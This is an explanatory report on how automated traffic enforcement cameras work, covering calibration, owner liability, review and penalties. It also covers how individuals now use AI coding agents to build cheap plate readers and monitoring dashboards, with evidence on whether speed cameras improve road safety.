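# Cheap AI-built surveillance tools and the record of traffic enforcement cameras

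## How a traffic camera turns a passing car into a fine

Automated traffic enforcement uses cameras and sensors to detect traffic offences and issue tickets without an officer at the scene. It started with speeding and red lights, and some cities now also use it to catch drivers who hold a phone, don't wear a seat belt or block a bus lane. Until recently, a system like this needed a public contract and a vendor, a private company that supplies and often runs the cameras for a public body. AI coding agents, which write software from instructions in ordinary language, now let one person build a monitoring system for little money. The lessons that traffic cameras offer for these new systems depend a good deal on how a camera programme works, because the camera is a small part of it.

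### Measuring and photographing

Radar is one of three common ways to measure a passing car's speed. It sends microwaves at the car and compares the frequency of the reflection with the frequency sent. The difference is 2vf/c, where v is the car's speed towards the radar, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light, so at 40 mph a 24 GHz unit picks up a shift of about 2,900 hertz. Many units point across the road at an angle, so they measure only part of the car's speed. The software corrects for the angle, so a badly aimed unit gives a wrong speed.

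Road loops are coils of wire under the road. A passing car's metal disturbs one coil and then the next, and the system calculates the car's speed from the time between the two. In Britain, the Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires a loop system to take at least two readings, discard them if they differ by more than 2 mph, and otherwise show the lowest.

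Average-speed systems, which Americans call point-to-point, put a camera at each end of a stretch of road. Each camera records the plate and the exact time, and the system divides the distance by the time taken. A car that covers two miles in 100 seconds has averaged 72 mph, even if its driver slowed down at both cameras.

Wen Hu's *Red light running*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, a research body funded by US car insurers), describes a red-light camera connected to the traffic signal and to sensors just before the stop line. The camera photographs any vehicle that crosses while the light is red, so it does not need to measure speed. Many programmes allow a grace period of up to half a second.

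The photograph has to work as evidence, so British rules set detailed requirements for it. The date, time and place must be inseparable from the image, and the device's clock must stay within ten seconds of a broadcast time signal. An unattended camera immediately encrypts each image and attaches a code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. If someone breaks into the roadside cabinet, the equipment deletes its keys. The Home Office says the purpose is to leave drivers no credible claim of tampering.

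### Type approval and calibration

Type approval is a government's certification that a model of enforcement device may produce evidence. In Britain, the manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to test production models, and the Home Secretary then approves the type by name. For instance, the Home Office (2018) approved an average-speed camera that Siemens sells as SafeZone II. Once a type is approved, a court can accept the device's record without corroborating evidence, and the manufacturer may not change any part of the device, including its software, without the Home Office's permission.

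Approval covers only the camera model, so a technician also calibrates each device at least once a year by checking it against instruments of known accuracy. Dorset Road Safe, a local camera partnership in southern England, says on its *Type Approval* page that its operators also check the equipment before and after every session.

Automatic devices must also measure the speed a second time for every offence, using an independent method, and the system rejects the case if the two speeds differ by more than 10 percent. Suppose the radar reads 40 mph and the camera takes two photographs half a second apart. A car at 40 mph would move about nine metres between them. If the photographs show it moved only seven, the second speed is about 31 mph and the driver gets no ticket.

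American calibration practice varies by state and city. *Speeding into the Future*, a Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law blog post from about 2021, reports that Chicago calibrated its cameras weekly, while Washington and Denver did so once a year. The California State Assembly's *AB 645* analysis says the state's pilot law for speed cameras requires a yearly inspection by an independent calibration laboratory.

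### From a plate to a person

A person or software then reads the plate. Automatic plate recognition finds the plate in the picture, separates the characters and identifies each one. The enforcement programme sends the plate number to the state's motor vehicle agency, which returns the registered owner's name and address.

The owner of a car may not have been driving it when the camera recorded the offence. Most US programmes handle this with owner liability, which presumes that the registered owner is responsible. Hu describes two forms. Some states presume that the owner was driving but let the owner tell the authorities that somebody else was. Louisiana owners, for example, can sign an affidavit that they were not driving, as Land Line's *States adopt rules on red-light, speed cameras* (2025) explains. The other form, used in New York, treats the offence like a parking ticket, so it makes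 no difference who drove.

A few places hold the driver responsible rather than the owner, which takes more work. Arizona agencies have compared the photograph with the picture on the owner's driving licence. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) cites programmes that threw out up to 20 percent of recorded violations because the person photographed and the registered owner were of different sexes. Holding the owner liable avoids discarding those violations, but it sends some tickets to people who were not driving. Courts have not always accepted the presumption that the owner was the driver.

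Whether a driver can be ticketed depends on more than the speed limit. New York City's cameras trigger at 11 mph or more over the limit. Georgia's school-zone cameras may record violations only from an hour before classes to an hour after, and Illinois can issue a work-zone ticket only when workers are present. Software can apply the speed threshold at the roadside, but someone still has to confirm that enforcement was lawful at that place and time.

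### Human review

At this point the system produces a flag, which marks a particular vehicle as having committed the offence it is set to detect. In human review, a person checks that flag before anything happens to the owner. Hu calls it standard practice for trained police officers or authorised civilian employees to look at every picture or clip. In Britain an operator must verify each record before it can leave the viewing system. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that reviewers confirm that only one vehicle was in the detection zone, that the plate is legible and that the operator's log agrees with the photograph. Some jurisdictions use two reviewers and send disagreements to a supervisor. Many jurisdictions also review before they look up the owner, which keeps names out of the process until somebody has confirmed the offence.

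Who does the review varies by place. California calls for trained city employees to decide when to issue a notice. In New Orleans, the police do the review. The city's Office of Inspector General had earlier criticised their timeliness and quality control, but its *Traffic Camera Safety Program Follow-up* (2026) found that the department was now issuing almost all citations within the legal deadline.

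In New York City, the camera vendor, Verra, reviews the photographs first. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, examined this arrangement in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* (2024). Verra rejected 36.6 percent of all photographs in 2022 and 41.5 percent in the first half of 2023, Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported from the audit. Not all of these were machine errors, since the city has 80 categories of rejection, including one for emergency vehicles that were speeding legitimately. More troubling, the transport department could not tell whether Verra had rejected the right photographs.

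### Notice, contest and penalty

The owner receives the notice by mail. Under the California statute on FindLaw, a city has 15 days from the violation to issue it, and it must state the measured speed, the limit and the device's latest calibration. The Federal Highway Administration recommends that the notice include at least one photograph showing the context, a legible image of the plate and clear instructions for a hearing, and that the owner have at least 30 days to respond.

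These steps are part of due process, the notice, hearing and proof that the state owes a person before penalizing them. An owner can pay the ticket or contest it in a court or an administrative hearing, depending on the state. According to Hu, common grounds for contesting are that the car was stolen, that a legally required warning sign was missing, or that the driver moved into the junction to let an ambulance through.

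IIHS's *Safety camera laws* (2026) lists camera penalties by state, and they are usually lighter than those an officer would hand out. New York caps a first speeding ticket at $50 and a third within 18 months at $100, and keeps both off the driving record. Arizona treats a camera ticket like any other, with a fine of up to $250 and three points on the licence for speeding. Not paying can have worse consequences than the fine. Delaware suspends the licence of anyone who fails to pay a red-light penalty, which the District of Columbia is not allowed to do.

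In a typical American programme, the vendor installs and maintains the equipment and often does the first sorting of the pictures. A police officer or city employee approves the ticket, the state supplies the owner's name, and a court or hearing officer decides disputes. The vendor usually handles the evidence more than anyone else but has the least legal authority over the outcome.

### From speeding to phones and bus lanes

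Britain published its first approval rules for roadside radar in 1983 and 1984, and a 1991 Act opened the way to automatic cameras. The first US red-light programme began in New York City in 1992. US communities with red-light cameras peaked at 533 in 2012, according to IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows*, and had fallen to 351 by 2025. Hu lists fewer citations, weak finances and local opposition among the usual reasons for switching cameras off.

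Speed camera use, by contrast, has grown. New York State let New York City try the cameras in 20 school zones in 2013, then allowed them in 140 zones in 2014 and 750 in 2019, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2022). The city now has more than 2,200 speed cameras and permission to run them through 2030.

Newer systems detect behaviour that radar cannot measure. Jo Ellen Nott describes two of the companies behind them in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, an article for Criminal Legal News. Acusensus sells cameras that look into vehicles for phones and unfastened seat belts, and says that people review the likely offences on anonymised images. Hayden AI mounts cameras on buses to catch vehicles in bus lanes, and transit agencies in New York, Washington, Oakland and Los Angeles have used or pursued them. According to Planetizen (2025), New York City has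 issued more than 400,000 bus-lane tickets, thousands of them by mistake. The city also uses cameras that measure sound to fine loud vehicles, as described in the New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *2025 Annual Report for Noise Camera Enforcement Program* (2025).

Radar measures a car's speed, and a second instrument can check the reading. Cameras that detect phone use rely on software that sorts pictures into "phone" and "no phone". No second physical measurement can check the result, so more depends on the human reviewer's judgment.

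### Where cameras are legal

IIHS's *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) lists 342 US communities with speed cameras in January 2026, across 26 states and the District of Columbia. As of May 2026, nine states prohibit speed cameras and nine prohibit red-light cameras, counting South Carolina, which bans both except in emergencies. Seven states prohibit both, so eleven prohibit at least one kind. The Governors Highway Safety Association counted ten speed-camera bans in October 2025, and small differences like this probably come from how each organisation classifies states with partial rules. Some cities run cameras under local ordinances with no state law.

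Older figures still circulate, including the Berkeley post's count of just over 150 communities with speed cameras and eighteen states with camera bans. The number of communities has since more than doubled, and all current counts of states with bans are well below eighteen. Florida, California, Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota have all recently allowed speed cameras, according to NPR's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*, from August 2026. Federal support has weakened, however. In July 2026 the Federal Highway Administration removed speed cameras from its list of proven safety countermeasures, which it had cited in their favour in its 2023 guide.

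### Ticketing cameras and plate readers

A licence plate reader is a camera with software that turns pictures of number plates into searchable text, with the time and place. It records every plate that passes, up to 1,800 a minute according to the Berkeley post, whereas a fixed ticketing camera keeps a record only when a driver appears to break a rule. The two are easy to confuse because a ticketing programme may use the same software to read the plate on a violation photograph.

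Idaho law bars agencies from using plate readers as red-light cameras, except where there is a crash, but still lets them collect plate data for police work and traffic analysis. A plate reader can therefore record a driver's plate even when it can't be used to ticket them for running a red light.

In an average-speed system, the first camera has to record every car, because nobody can know which ones were speeding until they reach the second. The Federal Highway Administration acknowledges the worry about surveillance and suggests that agencies consider methods that do not store data on all vehicles.

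### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software from instructions in ordinary language, runs it and corrects errors until the program works. A user might ask for a program that reads plates from a driveway camera and lists every car that passes more than twice in a night. With such an agent, a person, neighbourhood group, landlord, shop or small town can take measurements, photograph cars, read plates and set rules without a technical staff or a large budget. The agent does not give them an approved device, a trained reviewer, lawful access to the owner's name or a hearing officer. A British manufacturer needs permission to alter its camera's software, but a landlord can have an agent change the rule without asking anyone. The landlord cannot fine anybody, but can still have a car towed, post its picture or call the police.

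Some people think cameras have made roads safer, and that cheaper tools would extend that benefit and let more people do the watching. Others expect systems without contracts, courts and auditors to do worse, because camera programmes had all three and still issued wrong tickets and faced pressure to raise revenue. Still others think the comparison is misleading, since a city with the power to fine and a neighbour with a plate reader can do quite different kinds of harm. The disagreement is about how often the systems are wrong, what process a person gets before something happens to them, who pays and who profits, and which laws apply to a private person who builds one.

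## What one person can now build with an AI coding agent

In 2026 Anthony Sistilli, a Canadian software engineer with a YouTube channel, used AI coding tools to build a licence plate reader that looks only for police cars. Public anger at Flock Safety, a US company that supplies plate readers to police departments, had got him interested in the subject, and he wondered "how hard is it to actually make a company like Flock?" Others have built monitoring systems in a similar way since early 2025, and their projects suggest which parts of a camera programme have become cheap.

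### A camera that looks for police cars

Sistilli bought a wall-mounted 4K security camera online, plugged it into his laptop and later fixed it to his car's dashboard (Wilkins, *Cops Not Happy When Man Creates Flock-Style Camera*, 2026). The camera cost $180 (TechSpot, *An engineer built a Flock-like camera to detect police cars*, 2026). Sistilli told an AI assistant what he wanted, and it wrote the software. The system used GPS data from his phone to record where it had seen each police car (Clark, *This Engineer's Cop-Tracking 'Flock Camera' Gets Him A Visit From The Police*, 2026).

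The first version lagged badly. It processed full 4K video, estimating the chance that each vehicle in view was a police car and trying to read its plate. A 4K frame has about 8.3 million pixels, so a camera running at 30 frames a second produces roughly 250 million pixels a second. A laptop that can't keep up either falls further behind the live video or skips frames, and an oncoming car may be in view for only a second or two.

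Sistilli lowered the resolution and split the work into two stages. The software now decided whether a vehicle was a police car, and tried to read the plate only if it was. This saves a lot of work because most cars aren't police cars. If reading a plate takes five times as much work as classifying a vehicle, and one vehicle in 100 is a police car, then doing both for all 100 vehicles takes 100 × (1 + 5) = 600 units of work. Classifying all 100 and reading one plate takes 100 + 5 = 105.

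Splitting the work also affects whose plates are recorded. An ordinary plate reader stores the plate of every car that passes, but Sistilli's never reads the plate of a car that it classifies as civilian. Classification mistakes therefore affect which plates it records. If the software recognises 80 percent of police cars and can read the plates of half of those, it captures only 40 percent. It would probably miss unmarked cars, and it might read the plate of a private security patrol.

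Lowering the resolution makes plates harder to read. If a 4K picture covers 15 metres of road from side to side, a 30-centimetre plate is about 77 pixels wide, which leaves 11 pixels for each of seven characters. At 1080p, each character gets between five and six, which is marginal even for good software. A program can avoid this loss by looking for cars in a shrunken copy of the frame and then cropping the plate from the original. Movement also blurs plates, since a car crossing the view at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, about the width of three characters. Commercial plate readers usually reduce this blur with very short exposures and infrared lamps.

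In an hour-long test, the system took two pictures of police cars, and the plates in both were hard to read. TechSpot describes the result as a working concept rather than a dependable tracking system, which seems right. Estimating how many police cars the software missed would also require a count of the ones that drove past.

Two officers from Peel Regional Police, which covers suburbs west of Toronto, visited Sistilli's home on 20 September, and he published a video about the visit on 7 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Canadian YouTuber builds 'Flock-like' camera to exclusively track police vehicles*. By his account, they were polite and asked what he intended to do with the information. They worried that repeated sightings could reveal where officers lived and when they worked, and that someone could use this to target them. Sistilli answered that civilians have the same worry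 about police plate readers. The officers replied that stricter disclosure rules for the police could expose active investigations.

### Counting illegal turns from a window

Traffi is an earlier and more finished project. SKC Future Industries' *Traffi*, the builder's own account from January 2025, describes a junction outside a lab window where drivers regularly ignored a "no right turn" sign. The builder, an experienced software engineer, attached a $25 camera and a $70 AI accelerator kit to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, and wrote the software with AI models in about three weeks. The device draws 7 watts, so running it all year uses about 61 kilowatt-hours, or around $10 of electricity at typical US prices.

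The software detects each vehicle, records which sides of the junction it enters and leaves by, and flags movements that the sign forbids. It stores every crossing and its time in a database, and streams the video on a public website with a delay of about ten seconds.

The AI models were most useful for tedious work. When Python was too slow, Claude converted the program to C++ and GStreamer, a free toolkit for handling video. Later the builder wanted the program to pick up new settings without a restart, and Claude wrote that in about ten seconds. Its method was wasteful, so the builder told it to use a better one, which took another ten seconds. The models were less useful for debugging, where they sometimes kept proposing the same fix after the builder had explained why it wouldn't work. The builder concluded that they still needed an experienced engineer to verify, test and integrate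 what they produced.

Those models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, along with two that the builder ran on a laptop, and all of them are now several generations old. Some of the other limits had little to do with AI. Traffi's video is only 432 pixels wide, so if the picture covers 20 metres of junction, a plate takes up six or seven pixels, too few to read. Traffi can count illegal turns, which might be enough to persuade a city to redesign the junction, but it can't identify the drivers. The builder planned to label footage from the junction next, to check the software against it, but until then Traffi had no measured error rate.

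### Other people's cameras on one screen

Some builders use cameras that are already installed. In March 2026 a PCMag reporter with no coding skill took two hours to build a website that gathers camera feeds from around the world, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google employee, built something similar on a larger scale. *An ex google dev vibe coded a Palantir-like surveillance clone* (Griffin, 2026) describes his dashboard, which combined Google's 3D map of the Earth with live public data. It tracked more than 6,700 commercial flights, used crowdsourced radio signals to follow military aircraft that consumer flight trackers often leave out, and projected live public camera feeds from cities such as Austin onto the map's buildings and streets. Griffin's title gives the build time as two hours, but Sidhu's own post about the project contradicts that.

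Sidhu and Sameh Khamis have since released a version called God's Eye View that anyone can install. It also shows ships, satellites, earthquakes and fires, and it can draw boxes and identifiers around the objects in view. McNally (2026), in *God's Eye View lets you play at being the CIA*, notes that most of these data are mundane on their own but more revealing on a single map. He thinks readers daunted by the installation can manage it with some help from ChatGPT. By August 2026, other developers had made 1,901 copies of the code to work on, according to OSS Insight's *bilawalsidhu/gods-eye-view*. Sidhu's official site offers the map "for you and your agents", inviting people to connect AI agents to the data as well as view it themselves.

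A dashboard like this is less worrying for people on the ground than it looks. Unlike aircraft and ships, cars and pedestrians don't broadcast their identities and positions. A public traffic camera shows the street, but to find one car or person, the viewer needs a camera in the right place and software that can pick them out.

### Helmets that report traffic offences

In January 2026, Pankaj Tanwar, a software developer in Bengaluru, built a system closer to traffic enforcement. Bhardwaj's *AI on the road* describes a webcam on a motorcycle helmet that feeds a small computer, where a Python script looks for people riding without a helmet, jumping signals, driving in the wrong lane or riding on the footpath. According to News Arena India, the computer was a Raspberry Pi running custom vision models, and it also logged the location of each violation it flagged.

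Tanwar posted pictures of the helmet and some of the offences it had flagged. Storyboard18's *Bengaluru police reach out to techie behind viral AI helmet* (2026) reports that the pictures spread quickly and that the city's police contacted him within days. The pictures show that the software can catch real offences, but not how often it is wrong, because Tanwar chose which ones to post.

A beginner has tried something similar. *Smart Police Helmet for Helmet Violation Detection* is a student's project page on the site of Hack Club, a network of coding clubs for teenagers. It describes a camera for police officers' helmets that would detect motorcyclists riding without a helmet and send them tickets by email and text message. The student had logged a little over two hours of work and had used AI tools to learn the image-processing library. The project is a plan and a first attempt rather than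 a working enforcement system, but a few years ago a beginner would have struggled to get that far in two hours.

### What current agents do, and what they leave to the user

By late 2026, people build small programs with agents so casually that they lose track of them. In *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, Willison, an experienced programmer, mentions a collection of 244 tools he has built through vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and using the result without reading the code closely. He distinguishes this from AI-assisted programming, where the programmer still takes charge of the code. To make the collection easier to browse, he used credits that were about to expire to have Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, analyse the code of every tool and sort the tools by the libraries and outside services they use.

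Agents can also work on software without its source code. In *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI*, Koebler (2026) reports on people who use AI to take apart, clone and modify finished programs. A hobbyist may therefore be able to change how a commercial camera behaves.

Dashboards have become cheap to build for the same reason. In Reuters Institute's *I vibe coded a complex data visualisation and analysis dashboard*, a journalist who built data maps of the Philippines with Anthropic's Claude Code wrote that cleaning and extracting data with agents "can feel like magic". A camera's log of times, places and plates is fairly similar to a messy government spreadsheet.

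Skill still matters, mostly for noticing that something is wrong. Sistilli knew enough to work out why his first version lagged and to ask for a different design. A landlord without that background might have given up or asked the agent to find the problem, which a current agent has a reasonable chance of doing. Errors that don't slow the program down are harder to catch. If it mistakes one kind of car for another, it still runs smoothly and its list of flags looks just as convincing.

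### Apps that leave their data open

An app that works well for its owner may still be open to anyone who finds its address. In May 2026 the security company RedAccess reported more than 5,000 AI-built apps with almost no protection. The campaign group Privacy International has also tested coding tools for privacy faults.

Such faults are easy to miss because they don't affect what the user sees. For example, a neighbourhood group might ask an agent for a website that lists every car on its street, then check that the page's search box works. If the database behind the page accepts requests from anyone, the group's searches will still work, so it may never notice the fault. A leak would do the most harm to the drivers on the list, who had no say in how the group built the site and may not know it exists.

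In The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World* (May 2026), Rohan Varma, the head of OpenAI's Codex team, says that anyone who expects AI-written code to work straight away will probably be disappointed. Engineers can have Codex check its own code for security problems and test a website much as a human visitor would. But Varma says human engineers are still responsible for reviewing the code of critical systems with millions of users, even at OpenAI. A small actor can ask for the same automatic checks but has no engineer to take responsibility for the result.

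SparrowMap, a volunteer network in Michigan, tracks government vehicles with spare phones pointed at the street. According to the project, software on each phone keeps the photograph and plate of a government vehicle for a public map. It destroys every other plate immediately and sends only an anonymous dot. Someone who broke into the server would find no private plates, as long as the software had classified the vehicles correctly. If it mistakes a private car for a government vehicle, the owner's plate goes on the public map.

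### Detection and plain-language search

Free models that run on cheap equipment can already recognise cars, so a builder no longer has to train one. Traffi's $70 accelerator handles 24 frames a second while the Raspberry Pi's main processor runs at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. SparrowMap's phone version runs in a browser tab. Its fuller desktop version needs about 2.5 gigabytes of models and preferably an Nvidia graphics card, which many gamers already own.

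Searching video in ordinary words has become practical too. Police have typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard" into Flock's search feature at least hundreds of times, and some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. ACLU of San Diego reports that Flock is also adding video to its plate readers, with live feeds or 15-second clips that police can search with AI. A newer Flock tool can watch several cameras for anyone who fits a written description, according to AInauten's *This Is Flock’s AI Search Tool for Cops*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. WIRED learned this by rebuilding the tool from code that Flock sends to officers' browsers.

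A common way to build this kind of search uses a model that has learned from many pictures with captions. The model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and turns a written description into another list of the same length. Training pushes the two lists close together when the words fit the picture. To search, the program computes the similarity

sim(p, d) = (p · d) / (|p| |d|)

between the description d and each stored picture p, and shows the pictures with the highest scores. OpenAI has offered one such model, CLIP, as a free download since 2021. Its smaller versions use 512 numbers per picture, which take up about two kilobytes. A camera that saves 10,000 pictures a day would need 20 megabytes a day for the lists, or a little over seven gigabytes a year, so they fit on a cheap memory card.

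A search like this ranks pictures but doesn't decide whether any of them is right. If someone looks for a man in a red jacket on a day when no such man walked past, the program still shows its closest matches, perhaps a woman in a red jacket or a man in an orange one. A plate number belongs to one vehicle, but another of the police searches, "Person wearing orange vest and construction hat", fits every worker on a building site.

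### Measuring speed

In a few minutes, an agent can write a program that estimates speed from video, since speed is distance divided by time. The hard part is measuring the distance on the road and the time in the video accurately.

Suppose a homeowner marks two lines 10 metres apart, mistakenly believes they are 11 metres apart, and films at 24 frames a second. A car at 40 mph covers the 10 metres in 0.56 seconds, or about 13 frames. If the software detects the car one frame late at the first line, it measures 0.52 seconds, divides 11 metres by that time, and gets nearly 48 mph. The second measurement in a British speed camera would catch an error that large.

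The homeowner can measure speed more accurately with a tape measure and a faster camera, and can check the result by driving past at a known speed. That might be good enough to show the town council that people speed on the street, but it falls far short of type approval and yearly calibration, and an agent can't do the physical part of the work. Builders of small systems have mostly avoided the problem by choosing offences that don't require measuring speed, such as a forbidden turn or a missing helmet. For those, someone has to label a lot of footage by hand to measure how often the software classifies correctly.

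### From a plate to a person

Public camera programmes get owners' names and addresses from the motor vehicle agency, but a private builder normally can't, however good the software is. Commercial companies can sometimes link a plate to a person by other means. The ACLU objects that Flock is linking its plate data to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and that this lets police get around legal checks on what they may find out.

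In a small area, though, a builder may not need an official record to identify a driver. A neighbour already knows who drives the blue hatchback, and a landlord usually has the tenants' plate numbers on file. Even a stranger can learn from repeated sightings, since a car that spends every night on the same driveway probably belongs to someone who lives there. The Peel officers had this worry about Sistilli. The lack of a name therefore protects a driver who passes through once much better than it protects someone the camera records every day.

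### Many cameras in many places

One $180 camera covers one stretch of road. A hundred would cost $18,000, plus power, mounting, internet connections and repairs, and the owner would need permission to put them on a hundred buildings or poles. Landes's *Mapping Flock Safety Cameras* reports that maps compiled by volunteers and campaigners list more than 140,000 plate-reader locations. Flock's customers can also search pictures from other places in its network, so a police department can use far more cameras than it pays for. I think this is the largest practical difference between a commercial network and anything one person can build.

 

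SparrowMap avoids the cost by recruiting volunteers who already have a phone and a window. Shops can also connect their outdoor security cameras. The shop's computer sends the project a picture of each vehicle, shrunk until nobody can read the plate, and the project's own computers check whether it is a patrol car. The network's reach depends on how many people join and keep their cameras running, which an agent can do little about.

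Police forces can collect road footage more easily because their vehicles already patrol the roads. IIIT-H, a technology institute in Hyderabad, describes a project that puts dashcams costing 8,000 to 10,000 rupees each (roughly $100) in patrol vehicles. Fixed cameras are expensive to install and maintain, and drivers soon learn where they are.

People without their own cameras can also use recordings that others publish. Hawking (2026), in *A YouTuber Figured Out How to Find Almost Anyone Using Airplane Sounds*, describes how a YouTuber called Colsto uses the faint sound of passing aircraft to work out where a video was filmed. A plane's pitch falls as it flies past because of the Doppler effect, which speed radar also uses, and how it falls depends on the microphone's location. Colsto's method doesn't require a coding agent, but an agent could make it much easier for other people to copy.

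### Authority to act on a flag

None of these builders could penalise anyone. Tanwar meant his helmet to alert the authorities, and the Hack Club student designed one for police officers to wear. A program can easily send an email that looks like a ticket, but the email is not enforceable unless a public body with the power to fine backs it.

A police force that accepted reports from a helmet like Tanwar's would have to check them. The plate-reading systems that Indian traffic police already use need people to help catch some kinds of offence, according to IIIT-H. Reports from hundreds of homemade devices, each with its own software and no measured error rate, would need at least as much checking, and officers' time has not become cheaper the way code has.

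## The case for cheaper monitoring: safer roads and more people able to watch

People who welcome cheap monitoring tools usually start with traffic cameras. They say that drivers slow down near cameras, crashes do less harm, and nobody has to meet an armed officer at the roadside. They also think cheap tools would let residents collect evidence that only a city could afford before, and let the public monitor officials. Few people hold all of these views. Road-safety researchers mostly defend public camera programmes, while people who build street counters mostly want better data.

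### Slower traffic in Maryland and San Francisco

Montgomery County, a Maryland suburb of Washington, began using speed cameras in May 2007 in school zones and on residential streets with limits of 35 mph or less. It had 56 fixed cameras, 30 portable ones and six vans, according to U.S. DOT's *Study in Maryland evaluates the long-term effects of a speed camera program* (2015). IIHS researchers measured speeds at camera sites six months before the program began and about seven and a half years after. They compared the change with that on streets in Fairfax and Arlington, two nearby Virginia counties without speed cameras. Anything that affected driving across the region, such as petrol prices, should have affected Virginia too.

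*Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland* (2016) reports that the cameras cut average speeds by 10 percent and made a vehicle 62 percent less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph. IIHS's own announcement gives the second figure as 59 percent.

The researchers also examined crashes from 2004 to 2013 and estimated the chance that a crash killed or incapacitated somebody. Cameras alone lowered that chance by 19 percent. After a 2009 state law raised the camera trigger from 11 to 12 mph over the limit and shortened school-zone hours, the chance rose by 8 percent, which could easily be random variation. In 2012 the county began moving cameras up and down a stretch of road so that drivers couldn't just brake for one known spot, and the chance fell by a further 30 percent. Together, the three changes amount to a 39 percent reduction (0.81 × 1.08 × 0.70 ≈ 0.61).

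This figure measures how severe crashes were, not how many there were, so a county could in principle get the same result with more crashes if the extra ones were minor. Still, the result fits the speed measurements, since lower speeds ought to make crashes less severe. ITS International's *Speed cameras yield long term safety benefits, IIHS study shows* reports that serious injuries also fell by 27 percent on the county's 40 mph roads, where the law did not allow cameras. Supporters take this as a sign that drivers who slow down for cameras also slow down elsewhere.

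Newer figures come from San Francisco, where the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) started running 33 speed cameras in March 2025 under California's pilot law. The agency measures speeds with air-filled tubes laid across the road before and after installation. According to SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026), the share of drivers at the camera sites who exceeded the limit by 10 mph or more fell from 11 percent to 2 percent after a year. Lindsey (2026), in *18 months in, San Francisco's speed camera pilot proves effective*, puts the drop at 84 percent after 18 months, up from 72 percent after six. Lindsey writes for Walk San Francisco, a pedestrian group that campaigned for eight years to get the cameras.

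The tubes matter because ticket counts are a poor measure of speeding. San Francisco issued more notices in early 2026 than in late 2025, partly because the vendor had improved the cameras and they caught a larger share of speeders. With only ticket counts, the city might have concluded that speeding was increasing.

According to SFMTA, a pedestrian hit at 40 mph has a 20 percent chance of surviving, compared with 90 percent at 20 mph.

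The San Francisco result is weaker evidence than Montgomery County's, because the city compared each street with its own past and not with similar streets that had no cameras. The agency that runs the cameras also did the evaluation. Chinn (2026), in *SFMTA report shows automated speed enforcement cameras are reducing speeds*, lists speeds, repeat violations, "egregious speeding" and compliance with the state's data rules as what the agency examined, but not crashes. The city also doesn't count crashes when it decides whether a camera site works. A site passes if it shows a sufficient fall in speeds, speeding vehicles or repeat offenders, according to SFMTA's *Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review*.

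San Francisco has more severe crashes now than when it adopted its road-safety plan in 2014, according to *SFMTA Report Shows Higher Number of Severe Crashes Now* (Rudick, 2026). This is little evidence about whether the cameras work, because the city's 33 cameras cover a tiny part of it.

About 63 percent of owners who get one notice don't get a second, according to the agency's report, quoted in *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026). The agency concludes that one notice is enough to change most drivers' behaviour. But the figure is hard to interpret, because some of those owners were visitors who never passed a camera again, and others got their first notice too recently to have had much time to get another.

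### Cameras that detect more offences

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) compares two kinds of camera in a large city in southern China. The older kind uses a sensor under the road and detects two offences, running a red light and driving the wrong way. The newer kind records video constantly and uses machine learning to detect up to thirty offences, including speeding and driving in the wrong lane. Both feed a database that automatically texts the offender about the fine.

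The researchers used police accident reports for 1,564 intersections from 2014 through 2016, while the city was installing both kinds of camera. They compared intersections that got a camera in that period with ones that got theirs later. Since the city eventually put cameras at all of them, the two groups were probably more alike than randomly chosen intersections would have been.

Accidents fell by about 8.3 percent near the newer cameras and showed no significant change near the older ones. Intersections without cameras averaged 0.474 accidents a month, so a newer camera prevented roughly one accident every two years. The percentage is approximate because the researchers had to use the logarithm of accidents plus one, since many intersections had no accidents in a given month.

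The pattern across accident types is more convincing than the total. The older cameras did reduce accidents caused by the two offences they detect. Neither kind of camera reduced accidents caused by drunk or unlicensed driving, which cameras can't detect. If better roads or safer cars had produced the improvement, those accidents should have fallen too.

This result is useful to supporters of cheap monitoring because the benefit came from software that recognises more kinds of bad driving. The newer cameras were also cheaper and easier to install because they needed no sensor under the road.

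### Regression to the mean

Cities often put cameras where many crashes have just happened, and this can make a useless camera look effective. Suppose a city has 500 equally dangerous junctions that average five crashes a year each. Some will have nine crashes in a given year by chance. If the city puts cameras at those junctions, they will average about five crashes the next year, a drop of about 44 percent, even if nobody turns the cameras on. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

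Regression to the mean could have affected the Chinese study, because the intersections that got newer cameras had had more accidents to begin with. But Cheng and colleagues found that accident trends at the two groups of intersections did not differ before installation, and that past accidents did not predict where the city put cameras. City officials told them that planners chose sites mainly by the density of roads and people, often years ahead. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

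This problem affects speed measurements much less than crash counts. A busy street may have five crashes a year but thousands of cars a day, so chance has little effect on the share of drivers who speed. San Francisco's fall from 11 to 2 percent is far too large to be due to chance, although something other than the cameras could have contributed.

Wilson, Willis and colleagues (2010), in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, reviewed the research on speed cameras for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. All the studies pointed towards lower speeds and fewer crashes, and the reviewers judged cameras worthwhile. They did not estimate the size of the benefit because the studies differed too much and many had weak methods. Later estimates still vary considerably. IIHS's *Speed safety cameras* cites a 14 percent drop in crashes at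 New York City's school-zone cameras during the hours they operated.

### Rear-end crashes at red lights

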